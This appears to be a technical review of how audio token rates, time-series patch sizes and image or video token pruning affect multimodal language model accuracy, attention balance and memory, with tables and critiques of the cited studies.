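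They got better results by having the model describe the frames in between. For each one-second gap, Qwen2.5-VL wrote a short summary of four intermediate frames, then answered from the original frames and the summaries together. Its scores rose to 0.273 and 0.482, higher than with one frame a second alone. But the method uses about five frames a second, the rate at which accuracy had peaked. Comparing it with ordinary sampling at that rate would be a fairer test of whether text summaries work better than video tokens.

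Bamman and colleagues tested a frame selector on Hollywood films. It starts with 8 frames and adds up to 12 more from a pool of 64, using CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text. Accuracy was 22.9% with Qwen3-VL-8B and 28.8% with Gemini 3 Flash, compared with 29.1% and 39.3% for 256 evenly spaced frames. The selector gave the models less than a tenth as many frames, so the test doesn't compare the two methods at the same number of frames. The selector also couldn't choose frames outside its pool, which are 84 seconds apart in a 90-minute film, and matching pictures to text helps little when the answer is in the dialogue.

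## Do finer audio tokens and time-series patches help or hurt?

As with video, the same audio clip can be encoded as a few coarse tokens or many fine ones. Around 12.5 tokens per second seems to be enough for speech. Doubling that rate rarely improves transcripts and sometimes makes answers to spoken questions worse, while halving it often reduces accuracy. There is no comparable rule of thumb for time series, because the evidence doesn't separate the effect of patch size from the effects of using different encoders and language models.

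Audio encoders produce more vectors than speech has words. *WAVPROMPT* (2022) compared an encoder's 50 vectors per second with about five text tokens per second in LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings, and added a layer to reduce the number of audio vectors. Comparing finished models reveals little about the best token rate. *FlexiSLM* (2026) describes a model that scored 62.6 overall with 6.25 audio tokens per second, against 62.4 for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B with 25, but the two models also differ in training and architecture.

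### Changing the rate and retraining

A better test is to train several versions of one model at different token rates. *Voxtral* (2025), which describes two open-weight audio models from Mistral, compares 50, 25, 12.5 and 6.25 tokens per second. In transcription, the word error rate (wrong, missing and added words divided by words spoken) hardly changed between 50 and 12.5 tokens per second, but at 6.25 it rose by more than a percentage point in French. On Llama Questions, a test of 300 spoken general-knowledge questions, 12.5 tokens per second beat 50 by 1.5 points, which is only four or five answers.

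Voxtral suggests that at 12.5 tokens per second, an audio token carries about as much information as a text token. But speech contains only three to five text tokens per second, so each audio token covers much less speech than a text token.

Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Analysis of Latent Dimensionality and Frame Rate in Continuous Audio Encoders*, trained 16 encoders with four token rates and four vector widths. They connected each to the same frozen language model, Qwen3.5-4B, and trained only a small adapter between them. Halving the token rate at a fixed width also halves how many numbers describe each second of sound, which could itself hurt performance. The table therefore includes only the four encoders that produce 3,200 numbers per second.

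| Tokens per second | Numbers per token | WER | Spoken questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 128 | 3.9% | 29.0% |
| 12.5 | 256 | 3.8% | 33.4% |
| 6.25 | 512 | 4.4% | 21.2% |
| 3.125 | 1,024 | 7.6% | 13.7% |

Of the three encoders that produce 6,400 numbers per second, the one at 12.5 tokens per second again scores highest on questions, with 34.6%, compared with 32.1% at 25 tokens per second and 26.6% at 6.25. Differences of a few points may still be luck, since Jung and colleagues report one training run per encoder and their error margins cover only the choice of test questions. The 8-point drop from 12.5 to 6.25 tokens per second is more convincing.

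Attention dilution could explain why 25 tokens per second did worse than 12.5, but another of their tests points to the encoder. To identify speakers, Jung and colleagues used no language model at all, only a simple classifier that read the average and spread of the encoder's output. On recordings of 1,211 speakers, accuracy was still 10 to 11 points higher at 12.5 tokens per second than at 25 for the three smaller widths. At the largest width, the advantage of 12.5 disappeared both for speakers and for questions. So at least part of the benefit seems to arise before any audio token competes with text for attention. (The slower encoders have extra trained layers to reduce the rate, which may have helped them.)

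A much larger effect appears in *Alignment Is All You Need* (2026), which varies how much the projector shrinks the output of four encoders. All four did best between 6.25 and 12.5 tokens per second on MMAU, a benchmark about speech, music and other sounds. With one encoder, apparently Whisper-large-v2, accuracy fell from 66.3% at 12.5 tokens per second to 46.1% at 25. The drop was 29 points on speech questions and 12 on sound questions. Going from 12.5 down to 3.125 lowered overall accuracy by only about 7 points. Voxtral lost little or no accuracy at 25 tokens per second, so this steep drop looks more like a training failure at that rate than a general effect of extra tokens.

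One result from the same experiments fits poorly with crowding out. With the Qwen3-Omni encoder, going from 6.25 to 12.5 tokens per second lowered the MMAU score by 2 points but raised instruction-following accuracy on a related benchmark from 67.7% to 77.4%. If the extra audio tokens had taken needed attention from the user's instructions, instruction-following accuracy should have fallen.

### How much each token can carry

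At low token rates, the main problem is often the capacity of each token. This is clearest in models that turn sound into discrete codes, because a code chosen from $K$ possibilities carries at most $\log_2 K$ bits. In *Which Speech Representation Better Matches Text-Native Reasoning?*, Ye, Tan and colleagues (2026) first reduced the rate while keeping 4,096 possible codes, or 12 bits per token. Word error rate (WER) rose sharply below 12.5 tokens per second. They then held the total at 600 bits per second, so each token carried 12 bits at 50 tokens per second and 288 bits at 2.08. WER on clean recordings stayed between 2.4% and 3.9% over the whole range, and was lowest between about 4 and 12.5 tokens per second.

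*Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (2026) reports a similar recovery. At 12.5 tokens per second, enlarging the codebook from 6,561 to 59,049 codes lowered WER on one English test from 15.4% to 12.5%, and larger codebooks made up for the loss from halving the rate. At 12.5 tokens per second, the larger codebook allows about 198 bits per second, still below the 317 that the smaller one allows at 25 tokens per second.

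For spoken questions, Ye and colleagues found the best results at 4.17 and 6.25 tokens per second, close to the 3.3 text tokens per second they measured in LibriSpeech. They suggest that long, redundant audio spreads attention too thinly, but they didn't measure attention. Their model also had to speak its answers, so at 50 tokens per second it had to generate about 15 audio tokens in place of each text token. These long outputs may have caused much of the drop in performance at high token rates. Jung and colleagues' model answered in text, and its accuracy was already far lower at 6.25 tokens per second than at 12.5.

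Ye and colleagues also stretched written questions by interpolating between the text embeddings, which adds tokens without adding words. In this fairly direct test of token inflation, Qwen3-4B kept more than 50% accuracy on MMLU at 0.8 to 2.2 times the normal length, but accuracy dropped sharply below 0.8. The upper limit probably doesn't apply to speech. Audio at 12.5 tokens per second has nearly four times as many tokens as its transcript, and the model still transcribed it well, perhaps because the projector had learned to produce vectors the language model could use.

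Voxtral pads each recording with silence to a multiple of 30 seconds, the length its encoder expects. If the padding also reaches the language model, as the description suggests, a five-second question takes 375 tokens instead of about 63, and most of them are nearly empty. Versions trained without padding did about as well on Llama Questions and English transcription, but their French WER was half a point worse.

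Some comparisons also favor the rate at which a model was already trained. *LLM can Read Spectrogram* (2026) found similar WER at 25 and 12.5 tokens per second, and attributed this to starting from weights trained at 12.5. *Speech Discrete Tokens or Continuous Features?* (2025) used a small language model, Qwen1.5-0.5B, and found that every reduction in the rate raised WER, more sharply once the rate fell to a third of the encoder's output rate. The best rate therefore depends on the encoder, the language model and their training.

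A shorter sequence also doesn't close the whole accuracy gap between spoken and written questions. *CORD* (2026) trains a model to reason about a recording as it would about the transcript. This narrowed the average gap from 15.3 to 8.9 points in Qwen2-Audio and from 10.9 to 6.0 in Step-Audio2-mini, without changing the token rate. However, the gap is measured against each model's original accuracy on text, so any general improvement in reasoning would also narrow the measured gap.

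### Why transcription needs the whole recording

Suppose a student records a lecture and asks a model when the exam takes place. A few seconds of audio contain the answer, and the model could do without most of the rest. To transcribe the lecture, however, the model needs every word, including the quiet and predictable ones. The same method of pruning audio tokens can therefore work well for answering questions and badly for transcription.

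Losing only part of a word can cause an error. *WAVPROMPT* reports 2.7 words per second for LibriSpeech, so at 12.5 tokens per second an average word spans four to five tokens. Dropping half the tokens at random would remove every token of only about 4% of words. But when Park and colleagues did this to Qwen3-Omni, WER on LibriSpeech rose from 1.1% to 42.9%. A word's remaining tokens often weren't enough to identify it, even though neighbouring tokens seem redundant.

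Park and colleagues' own method, Triage, chooses tokens according to how much attention they are likely to get. It first runs a model on unlabelled recordings and records, for each audio token, the attention it receives from the audio tokens in every layer and head. It then fits a linear formula to predict this quantity from the encoder's output $e_i$ for token $i$:

$$s_i = w^\top e_i + b$$

Ridge regression, a form of least squares that penalizes large weights, fits the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ in seconds. Computing the score for a new recording takes one vector multiplication per token and can be done before the language model runs.

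The formula's predicted attention rankings correlated with the actual rankings at 0.69 or higher in 11 of 13 models, but the method failed on two older Qwen-Audio models. Using loudness instead never gave a correlation above 0.29 in the seven models where the two were compared. The predictions also help identify important tokens. On Voxtral, deleting the 10% of tokens with the highest predicted attention raised word error rate (WER) by 53 points more than deleting equally loud tokens.

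The recording comes before the question, so the audio tokens can't attend to the question and the score doesn't depend on it. That would be a serious weakness if each question drew attention to different parts of the recording, but on Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, attention from the end of the prompt went to largely the same tokens whatever the question. For two questions about the same passage, the quarters of the tokens that received the most attention had an overlap of 0.71 (shared tokens divided by all tokens in either set), compared with 0.14 for random quarters.

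### How Triage cuts the audio

For transcription, Triage divides the recording into equal stretches of time and passes only the highest-scoring token from each to the language model. The selected tokens therefore cover the whole recording.

Multiple-choice questions get two cuts. The first keeps the highest-scoring tokens, wherever they are. The language model then processes them together with the question for two layers, and Triage ranks them again using the attention they received from the question and the rest of the prompt after the audio. The combined score is

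$$\gamma_i = \alpha_i\, r_i^{\text{observed}} + (1 - \alpha_i)\, r_i^{\text{predicted}}$$

Both $r$ values are percentile ranks. The weight $\alpha_i$ is larger when the attention heads agree on a token, so the prediction counts for more when they disagree. The second cut keeps the tokens with the highest combined scores.

Triage decides how much to prune by comparing the model's output after pruning with its output on the full recording. The conservative budget allows a drift of up to 0.08 between the two, and the aggressive budget allows up to 0.20. Drift is the word error rate (WER) between the two transcripts or, for multiple-choice questions, the drop in the probability of the original answer. The table averages Park and colleagues' results over three transcription tests and three multiple-choice tests.

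| Model | WER, full audio | Conservative | Aggressive | Accuracy, full audio | Conservative | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 15.0% | 15.8% | 16.2% | 77.1% | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 2.3% | 4.1% | 7.5% | 83.6% | 83.1% | 81.8% |
| Voxtral | 3.2% | 4.6% | 10.2% | 73.3% | 72.3% | 68.4% |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 4.9% | 7.0% | 33.1% | 69.4% | 67.9% | 62.8% |

At the conservative budget, every individual WER and accuracy stayed within 4 points of the full-audio result. Triage removed between a tenth and a half of the tokens for transcription, and up to 65% for questions. At the aggressive budget it compressed the audio 2.2 to 5 times on multiple choice and lost 3.7 points on average. DART, an alternative that removes similar tokens, lost another 4.3 points at the same compression. (Park and colleagues ran these alternatives themselves.)

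Aggressive pruning damages transcription. Triage had a lower WER than every alternative in all 12 cases, but its average WER of 33% on Phi-4 would make a transcript nearly useless. Even Qwen3-Omni made more than five times as many errors on LibriSpeech after losing half its tokens, which left about 6.5 per second. Jung and colleagues saw WER rise by less than one point when they trained encoders to produce 6.25 tokens per second instead of 12.5. A trained encoder can pack the content of a dropped token into its neighbour, while Triage has to work with the tokens as they are.

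At the conservative budget, removing audio tokens raised accuracy in only 3 of the 12 multiple-choice cases, by at most 1.8 points, which suggests that surplus tokens weren't doing much harm. One transcription result did improve when 40% of the tokens were removed. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B's word error rate on recorded talks fell from 21.5% to 19.5%, but that test had only seven talks.

The clearest benefit of compressing audio tokens is that longer recordings fit in the context. Triage cuts tokens before they take up positions, so compressing them 2.86 times raises the audio that fits in Qwen2.5-Omni-3B's context from 21.8 to about 62 minutes. Park and colleagues tested this on 90 readings of stories, 20 to 43 minutes long, of which only six fit in full without compression. The model answered 58.4% of the questions correctly with Triage, compared with 53.8% when each recording was cut off at the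 limit and 55.8% when combining its answers on one-minute pieces by vote.

### Patch length and stride

In time-series models, patch length and stride involve the same tradeoff. Shorter patches give the language model a separate token for each small movement but lengthen the sequence. A shorter stride also adds tokens, but it makes a patch boundary less likely to split an important pattern.

With patches of $p$ points and a stride of $s$ points, the longest event that is sure to fall completely inside at least one patch is $p - s + 1$ points long. The table applies this limit to one lead of a ten-second electrocardiogram (ECG) with 500 measurements per second.

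| Patch length | Stride | Tokens | Time per patch | Longest event sure to fit in one patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 | 312 | 32 ms | 1 point |
| 16 | 8 | 624 | 32 ms | 18 ms |
| 64 | 64 | 78 | 128 ms | 1 point |
| 64 | 32 | 155 | 128 ms | 66 ms |

Patches of 64 points with a stride of 32 produce half as many tokens as non-overlapping patches of 16, and they keep longer events within a single patch. However, each token then covers 128 milliseconds of heartbeat, and the language model has to recover any finer detail from a single vector.

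A longer patch doesn't have to lose that detail. OpenTSLM's encoder first maps the $p$ points of a patch linearly to a vector. If the vector has at least $p$ entries, the map can preserve every value, just as a speech token with enough bits can cover a longer stretch of sound. Whether later layers keep the detail and the language model can use it depends on training.

The opposite extreme is to write every number out as text, which *OpenTSLM* compares with using patches. On 2.56-second recordings of movement, with 128 values on each of three axes, the best language model fine-tuned on digits had an F1 score of 60.4, compared with 65.4 for the best model with patches. On 30-second recordings of brain activity, the scores were 9.1 and 69.9. Fine-tuning on digits ran out of memory on 12-lead ECGs, which took about 80,000 tokens each. So very fine tokens failed on long inputs, but these results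 don't show whether attention dilution was the reason.

Longer patches wouldn't necessarily correct the balance of attention either. In ChatTS, text dominated even though the input had only half as many time-series tokens as text tokens.

### Patches in the prompt or behind cross-attention

OpenTSLM comes in two designs. SoftPrompt puts the patch tokens between pieces of text in the prompt, where they compete with the text for attention. Flamingo, named after the older image model, uses cross-attention and a fixed number of vectors per series. The table compares the two designs, both with Llama-3.2-3B and a time-series encoder trained from scratch.

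| Task | F1, SoftPrompt | F1, Flamingo | Training memory, SoftPrompt | Training memory, Flamingo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about synthetic series | 97.4 | 90.1 | 8 GB | 61 GB |
| Activity from movement | 64.9 | 62.8 | 14 GB | 64 GB |
| Sleep stage from brain activity | 54.4 | 45.5 | 20 GB | 63 GB |
| Questions about 12-lead ECGs | 33.7 | 40.3 | 87 GB | 72 GB |

SoftPrompt did better on the three tasks with less data per question, and Flamingo did better on the ECGs. That fits the idea that many patch tokens eventually hurt, but the methods differ in more than how tokens compete for attention, since SoftPrompt fine-tunes the language model while Flamingo leaves it frozen and trains new layers. Training results also seem to vary a lot from model to model. SoftPrompt scored 69.9 on sleep stages with the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, 15 points more than with the 3B model.

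The encoder matters as much as the design. Using Chronos-2, a forecasting model pretrained on many time series, as the encoder raised Flamingo's sleep score from 45.5 to 61.5 on Llama-3.2-3B and from 51.4 to 68.3 on the smaller Gemma-3-270M. That last score is almost as high as the best SoftPrompt result.

Gemma-3-270M scored 1.4 on the movement task with patches in the prompt (SoftPrompt) and 57.8 with Flamingo. *OpenTSLM* attributes such failures to small models running out of context, but the movement recordings have only 384 values in total, which would fit easily in Gemma's context of about 32,000 tokens even at one token per value. The model may instead have failed to learn to use the patch tokens, or to answer in the required format.

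For memory, length has a clear effect. These are the measurements from training Llama-3.2-1B on random series.

| Length and number of series | SoftPrompt | Flamingo |
|---|---|---|
| 1 series of 10 points | 2.6 GB | 20.4 GB |
| 1 series of 1,000 points | 3.6 GB | 20.4 GB |
| 1 series of 10,000 points | 29.5 GB | 20.4 GB |
| 2 series of 10,000 points | 93.3 GB | 20.4 GB |
| 5 series of 10,000 points | out of memory | 21.0 GB |

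SoftPrompt's memory growth is closer to quadratic than to exponential, although *OpenTSLM* calls it exponential. Quadratic growth is expected when every token can attend to every earlier one. With Gemma-3-1B, one series of 10,000 points took 19.2 GB, two took 43.6 GB and five took 164.5 GB. If the growth between the first two figures had been exponential, five series would have taken more than 500 GB. Flamingo's memory use hardly changes because its language model always processes the same number of vectors. For short series, Flamingo uses more memory than SoftPrompt because its extra layers take up memory whatever the input.

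### Summary windows that widen

TimeOmni-o1, from Zhang and colleagues, gets its patch vectors from Chronos-2 and summarizes each window of vectors in eight tokens. Another 16 tokens summarize the whole series, and one carries its scale.

With $N$ patch vectors, the settings give $W = 3 + \tfrac{4}{3}\log_2 N$ windows, rounded to a whole number and capped at 23. The prompt therefore contains $17 + 8W$ time-series tokens. The table shows the effect for a single-channel series.

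| Patch vectors | Windows | Tokens in the prompt | Patches per window, about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 11 | 105 | 6 |
| 1,024 | 16 | 145 | 64 |
| 32,768 | 23 | 201 | 1,425 |
| 1,048,576 | 23 | 201 | 45,600 |

A series 512 times as long takes less than twice as many tokens. For short series, the scheme adds tokens, turning 64 patches into 105 summaries. For the longest series, eight tokens summarize tens of thousands of patches, so one irregular heartbeat in a day-long recording could easily be lost.

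On a benchmark covering 12 fields, TimeOmni-o1 averaged 84.2, compared with 74.9 for the same language model fine-tuned to read the numbers as text. The advantage was largest in energy, at 78.1 against 54.4. Zhang and colleagues suggest that digits, besides lengthening the prompt, draw attention to single values at the expense of trends and cycles, but they report no attention measurements to show this. TimeOmni-o1 also used a pretrained encoder, so its advantage can't all be credited to the shorter prompt.

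TimeOmni-o1 also did well on ECGs, answering 58.0% of OpenTSLM's ECG questions correctly, against 46.3% for OpenTSLM's best published model. At most 201 tokens were evidently enough to beat the earlier result, although TimeOmni-o1 has a larger language model, with 9 billion parameters to OpenTSLM's 3 billion.

### Forecasts that barely depend on text

Time-series patches are most often used for forecasting, but a more accurate forecast doesn't show that a model balances attention better between text and numbers. Many forecasting models, including Chronos-2, take no text. Their errors can show how much detail a patch should keep, but not whether a written instruction gets less attention as the number of patches grows.

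Even forecasters built on language models may not need their text inputs. Sun, Qian and Tsang (2025) removed the text from two such models, TimeLLM and CALF, in *Exploring the Effectiveness and Interpretability of Texts in LLM-based Time Series Models*. With GPT-2 as the language model, TimeLLM's squared error on a standard dataset of electricity-transformer measurements was 0.419 without text and 0.448 with it. CALF also did better without text on four of seven datasets. Text helped in some other cases, including with Llama 2. But replacing more of the text with random vectors didn't reliably make forecasts worse, so the models may have been making little use of its meaning. Changing the patch length in such a model could therefore improve the forecast without showing whether patches compete with text.

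TimeOmni-o1's forecasting task would be a better place to test the balance between text and time series, because its text describes events such as a holiday or a heatwave. The model's average error was about 10% lower than that of its fine-tuned forecaster working without text, and its forecasts got worse when it was given the description of a different event. Researchers could shorten the patches or lengthen the history, then check whether the forecasts still respond to the event.

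## What happens when redundant tokens are removed?

If redundant tokens upset the balance of attention, removing them should make attention more even. If the imbalance also causes wrong answers, accuracy should rise too. Token pruning drops some tokens, and token merging combines similar ones. Most work of this kind is on images and video, and its main aim is speed. For audio, Triage saved space but seldom improved answers.

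### Three ways to choose the tokens

FastV, described in *An Image is Worth 1/2 Tokens After Layer 2* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), ranks image tokens by the attention they get inside the language model. It has two settings, a layer $K$ and a percentage $R$. All tokens pass through the first $K$ layers. FastV then averages the attention each image token receives from all other tokens and drops the lowest-ranked $R$ percent for the remaining layers. With $K = 2$ and $R = 50\%$, the clip with the cups would enter the third layer with 392 video tokens instead of 784.

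Chen and colleagues estimate the cost of one layer with $n$ tokens as

$$4nd^2 + 2n^2d + 2ndm$$

where $d$ is the length of a token's vector and $m$ is the width of the feed-forward network. At these lengths, nearly all of the cost is proportional to $n$. A 32-layer model that halves its image tokens after layer 2 therefore does about $(2 + 30 \times 0.5)/32 = 53\%$ of the original work on them.

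The question has little influence on this ranking. LLaVA-1.5 has 576 image tokens and usually fewer than 100 text tokens, so most of the attention in the average comes from other image tokens, which can't attend to a question that follows them.

FasterVLM chooses tokens before the language model runs. LLaVA-1.5's image encoder has an extra class token that summarizes the whole picture, and FasterVLM scores patch $i$ by the attention it gets from that token, averaged over the encoder's $H$ heads:

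$$s_i = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} a^{(h)}_{\text{class} \to i}$$

To remove 90% of the 576 tokens, the software keeps the 57 with the highest scores. The user's question doesn't affect which tokens it keeps, so a small cup in the background may disappear even when the user asks about it. According to *Clustering and Token Denoising for Faster and More Robust VLMs* (2026), FasterVLM kept 90% of the original performance after removing 95% of the tokens. In *Beyond Text-Visual Attention*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) developed the idea into VisPruner, which also keeps some patches that differ from the rest, to cover the background.

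Neither ranking detects duplicates. In *FrameFusion*, Fu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that 55% of the 10% of video tokens that received the most attention in LLaVA-Video-7B were near-copies of the token at the same position in the previous frame (cosine similarity above 0.9). Their method merges such copies first. It compares each token only with the one at the same position in the previous frame and links the two if their similarity exceeds a threshold. Links can form chains, so a patch of blank wall that looks the same in eight frames becomes a group of eight tokens. The method replaces each group with its average, stored at the earliest position. It repeats this in the first few layers until few similar pairs remain, then prunes by attention, as FastV does, to reach the target number of tokens.

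Merging also changes the balance within the video. In the earlier example with nineteen wall tokens and one cup token, merging the wall tokens into one raises the cup's weight from 3.3% to 8.3%, even though the video's total falls from 66% to 17%.

### Random and informed removal

Wu and colleagues tested their account of attention dilution by pruning image tokens from LLaVA-1.5. They removed 50%, 75% or 90% of the tokens, either at random or with FastV or FasterVLM, and measured the MDI and the accuracy on MMMU-Pro. The table shows the results for 90% removal.

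| Model | Removal | MDI, last two layers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | None | 15.6 | 33.2% |
| | Random | 3.5 | 30.3% |
| | FastV | 3.5 | 33.4% |
| | FasterVLM | 3.5 | 33.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | None | 17.7 | 34.6% |
| | Random | 3.8 | 31.5% |
| | FastV | 3.7 | 33.9% |
| | FasterVLM | 3.7 | 34.3% |

All three methods lowered the MDI by almost the same amount, but random removal reduced accuracy by about three points, while the informed methods reduced it little or not at all. The MDI therefore can't explain the difference in accuracy. With random removal, the loss of useful patches could still have offset a benefit from better balance. If so, accuracy should improve with informed selection, but the 7B model gained at most half a point and the 13B model lost up to 0.7.

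The equal MDIs are surprising because FastV keeps the tokens that got the most attention when it made its choice, and those should also get more attention than random ones in the last layers. They didn't, which suggests that early attention predicts late attention poorly. FastV's MDI in the first two layers also fell, from 1.9 to 0.8, although the original method leaves those layers untouched. Wu and colleagues chose which tokens to keep during the first few steps of the answer, so their version may have removed the rest from every layer afterwards.

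Like the study's other results, these have no error bars. If Wu and colleagues used all 1,730 questions in the benchmark's standard set, FasterVLM's lead over the full input on the 7B model amounts to eight questions, which could easily be chance. Its lead over random removal is better supported, ranging from 1.8 to 3.4 points across all three removal rates and both models.

On 500 questions from MMBench, a general test of image understanding, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 73.4% with all its image tokens. With 75% of them removed, it scored 73.6% using informed selection and 70.6% using random removal. With 90% removed, it still scored 72.6% using informed selection.

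Video was the only input type for which informed token selection clearly outperformed keeping all the tokens. Wu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 2,000 questions from MVBench and removed half the video tokens at an intermediate layer.

| Video tokens | Accuracy | MDI |
|---|---|---|
| All | 61% | 524 |
| Half, most attended | 64% | 272 |
| Half, random | 58% | 314 |

A three-point difference is about 60 questions, too many to dismiss as noise. Random removal also greatly lowered the MDI, but the score fell by three points. Removing tokens therefore isn't enough to improve the answers, and the gain must depend on which tokens remain.

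### The image's share of attention shrinks

Wu and colleagues describe this as rebalancing attention, which is right for attention per token. The image's total share moves the other way. From the definition of the MDI, that share is

$$A_O = \frac{|O|}{|O| + \text{MDI} \times |T|}$$

The table applies this to FasterVLM on LLaVA-1.5-7B, with the average of 117.3 text tokens.

| Image tokens left | MDI, last two layers | Image's share | Average image token | Average text token |
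|---|---|---|---|---|
| 576 | 15.6 | 24% | 0.04% | 0.65% |
| 288 | 8.8 | 22% | 0.08% | 0.67% |
| 144 | 5.8 | 18% | 0.12% | 0.70% |
| 57 | 3.5 | 12% | 0.22% | 0.75% |

After pruning, each remaining image token gets about five times as much attention as before, but the image as a whole gets about half as much, and the text gains the difference. (Shares calculated from the AEI are higher, falling from 43% to 20%, and the directly measured share for the full input was 28%, so only the direction of the change is reliable.) If the concern is that the image as a whole gets too little attention, pruning should make the problem worse.

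The MDI fell 4.5-fold, about as much as it rose when Wu and colleagues gave ChatTS ten copies of a time series. In a single head with fixed logits, the MDI wouldn't have changed and the image would have kept only 3%. The results of both experiments are consistent with heads that specialize in one kind of input.

On MVBench, the total attention on the video did depend on which video tokens were kept. Going by the MDI, the ratio of attention on the video to attention on the text fell by only about 4% when the most attended half was kept, and by 17% when a random half was kept. So the least attended half had been getting very little attention.

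### Tests that barely need the picture

Pruning looks safest on benchmarks that don't depend on visual detail. Chen and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on two captioning datasets, on everyday visual questions (A-OKVQA), and on MMMU, the exam-style benchmark from which MMMU-Pro was developed. The captioning scores measure agreement with human-written captions.

| Image tokens removed | Nocaps captions | Flickr30k captions | A-OKVQA | MMMU |
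|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8 | 67.9 | 76.7% | 34.8% |
| 50% after layer 2 | 99.7 | 67.5 | 77.0% | 34.4% |
| 90% after layer 2 | 72.1 | 43.7 | 70.1% | 35.0% |
| 90% after layer 5 | 88.6 | 59.3 | 70.6% | 33.9% |
| 90% at random, before layer 1 | 7.0 | 53.2 | 66.8% | 34.7% |

MMMU hardly registered any of this. Even throwing away 90% of the image at random before the language model saw it cost a tenth of a point, so a stable MMMU score is no evidence that a pruning method keeps the right tokens. Captions suffered badly, as one would expect when each phrase may need a different part of the picture. (The random row is odd, since it beats FastV on one captioning dataset and collapses on the other. The 7.0 may come from something other than lost detail, such as captions in the wrong form.)

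Results for FastV also differ widely between studies. In Wu and colleagues' test, removing 90% of the tokens with FastV did not lower LLaVA-1.5-7B's score on MMMU-Pro. Takezoe and colleagues report that the same model kept only 71% of its performance across eight benchmarks when FastV removed 89% of the tokens, compared with 94% for VisPruner. On POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if particular objects are in a picture, the score with FastV fell from 85.9 to 48.0.

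*Are We Using the Right Benchmark* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares pruning with a much simpler method, shrinking the image. Halving the image's width and height removes 75% of the tokens in Qwen2-VL-7B. The table compares this with three methods that remove the same number of tokens: FastV, VisionZip (which uses the encoder's attention, like FasterVLM, and merges some tokens) and DART (which removes similar tokens).

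| Benchmark | Full image | Smaller image | FastV | VisionZip | DART |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench | 78.9 | 75.0 | 73.7 | 71.1 | 72.5 |
| MMStar | 57.1 | 50.1 | 44.6 | 47.2 | 47.2 |
| POPE | 88.4 | 86.2 | 84.5 | 87.1 | 84.7 |
| OCRBench (reading text) | 80.7 | 64.9 | 42.0 | 42.1 | 52.5 |
| ChartQA (reading charts) | 81.6 | 65.0 | 58.1 | 66.9 | 52.7 |

Averaged over eight benchmarks, the model kept 91% of its original performance with the smaller image and 85% with the best pruning method. Liao and colleagues conclude that many questions in general benchmarks need only a rough view of the picture. They then split the questions by whether the model could answer them from the smaller image. With the pruning methods, the model correctly answered, on average, 85–87% of the questions it could answer from the smaller image, but only 50–54% of the others.

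The comparison favors shrinking in one respect, because Qwen2-VL was trained on images of many sizes but probably not on images with patches missing. But with 89% of the tokens removed, shrinking scored 24.8 on ChartQA and VisionZip scored 48.4, presumably because shrinking made the labels illegible while VisionZip kept some of them at full size.

For every method in the table, scores fell most on the two reading tests, OCRBench and ChartQA. At 75% removal, every method lost at least 15 points on OCRBench. A picture of a printed page has few redundant tokens, and these results suggest that removing three quarters of its tokens also removes content.

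For video, tests that hide an item in a long clip are more demanding than general questions. With 30% of the video tokens left, FastV's score on one such test fell from 90.7% to 69.3% in LLaVA-Video-7B, while FrameFusion's was 90.0%. On Video-MME without subtitles, where the full input scored 63.2%, the two methods were much closer, at 58.7% and 61.3%. Fu and colleagues also found that on the hidden-item tests, merging gave better accuracy for the same computation than sampling fewer frames. (Choosing whole frames with the question in mind is a separate approach.)

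### Early layers rank tokens badly

A method has to remove tokens early to save the most computation, but that is when the language model's attention is least informative. Zhang and colleagues ran FastV's procedure on 1,000 image-text pairs in LLaVA-1.5-7B and found that it mostly kept patches from the bottom of the picture, the familiar position bias. They then kept only one quarter of the positions at a time. In the early layers, the model did best with patches from the middle of the picture, even though the bottom patches got the most attention. The difference faded after about layer 10.

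Giving all image tokens the same position improved results on every benchmark tested, but removing tokens by attention ranking still did worse than random removal on some, especially POPE. Zhang and colleagues think the attention is too evenly spread to show which patches are important. In the image encoder, by contrast, the top 20% of patches receive about 80% of the class token's attention.

Takezoe and colleagues trace most of the position bias to attention between image tokens, which FastV includes in its average. Attention from the text was much less biased. To see which layers rank tokens well, they ran the model once to record its attention at every layer, then ran it again and removed 90% of the image tokens at layer 2, ranking them by the recorded attention. Rankings by text attention from about layer 8 onwards preserved over 95% of the original performance, but rankings from the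 deepest layers worked less well. A practical method can't use attention from later layers to remove tokens at layer 2 without running those layers first, which adds computation.

The encoder's ranking is also flawed, because its class token often attends to background patches that act as sinks. When Takezoe and colleagues picked patches at random from foreground objects, the model did about as well as when they used the class token's ranking of the whole picture.

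*When Text Matters* (2026) combines the two signals. It removes some tokens early using the encoder's attention, then selects from the remaining tokens halfway through the language model using attention from the text. Merging may be easier, since Fu and colleagues found that the ranking of tokens by similarity stayed almost the same from layer to layer, while the ranking by attention kept changing.

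### When does a model stop needing the image?

Some 2026 experiments removed every image token at once to find out when a model stops using them. *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* removed them after a model had written 50, 100, 200 or 300 tokens of its answer. The results below are for Qwen3-VL.

| Image removed after | WeMath, 8B | HallusionBench, 8B | LogicVista, 32B |
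|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 72.3% | 73.8% | 51.6% |
| 50 tokens | 64.6% | 73.9% | 27.9% |
| 100 tokens | 69.9% | 73.6% | 35.5% |
| 200 tokens | 71.7% | 73.9% | 46.0% |
| 300 tokens | 72.0% | 73.8% | 47.5% |

The study recommends removing the image about 200 tokens into the answer as a general compromise. Removing it earlier clearly hurt performance on mathematics (WeMath) and logic puzzles (LogicVista), so the model was still using the image well into the answer. On HallusionBench, which tests whether models misread pictures and diagrams, the model no longer needed the image after 50 tokens.

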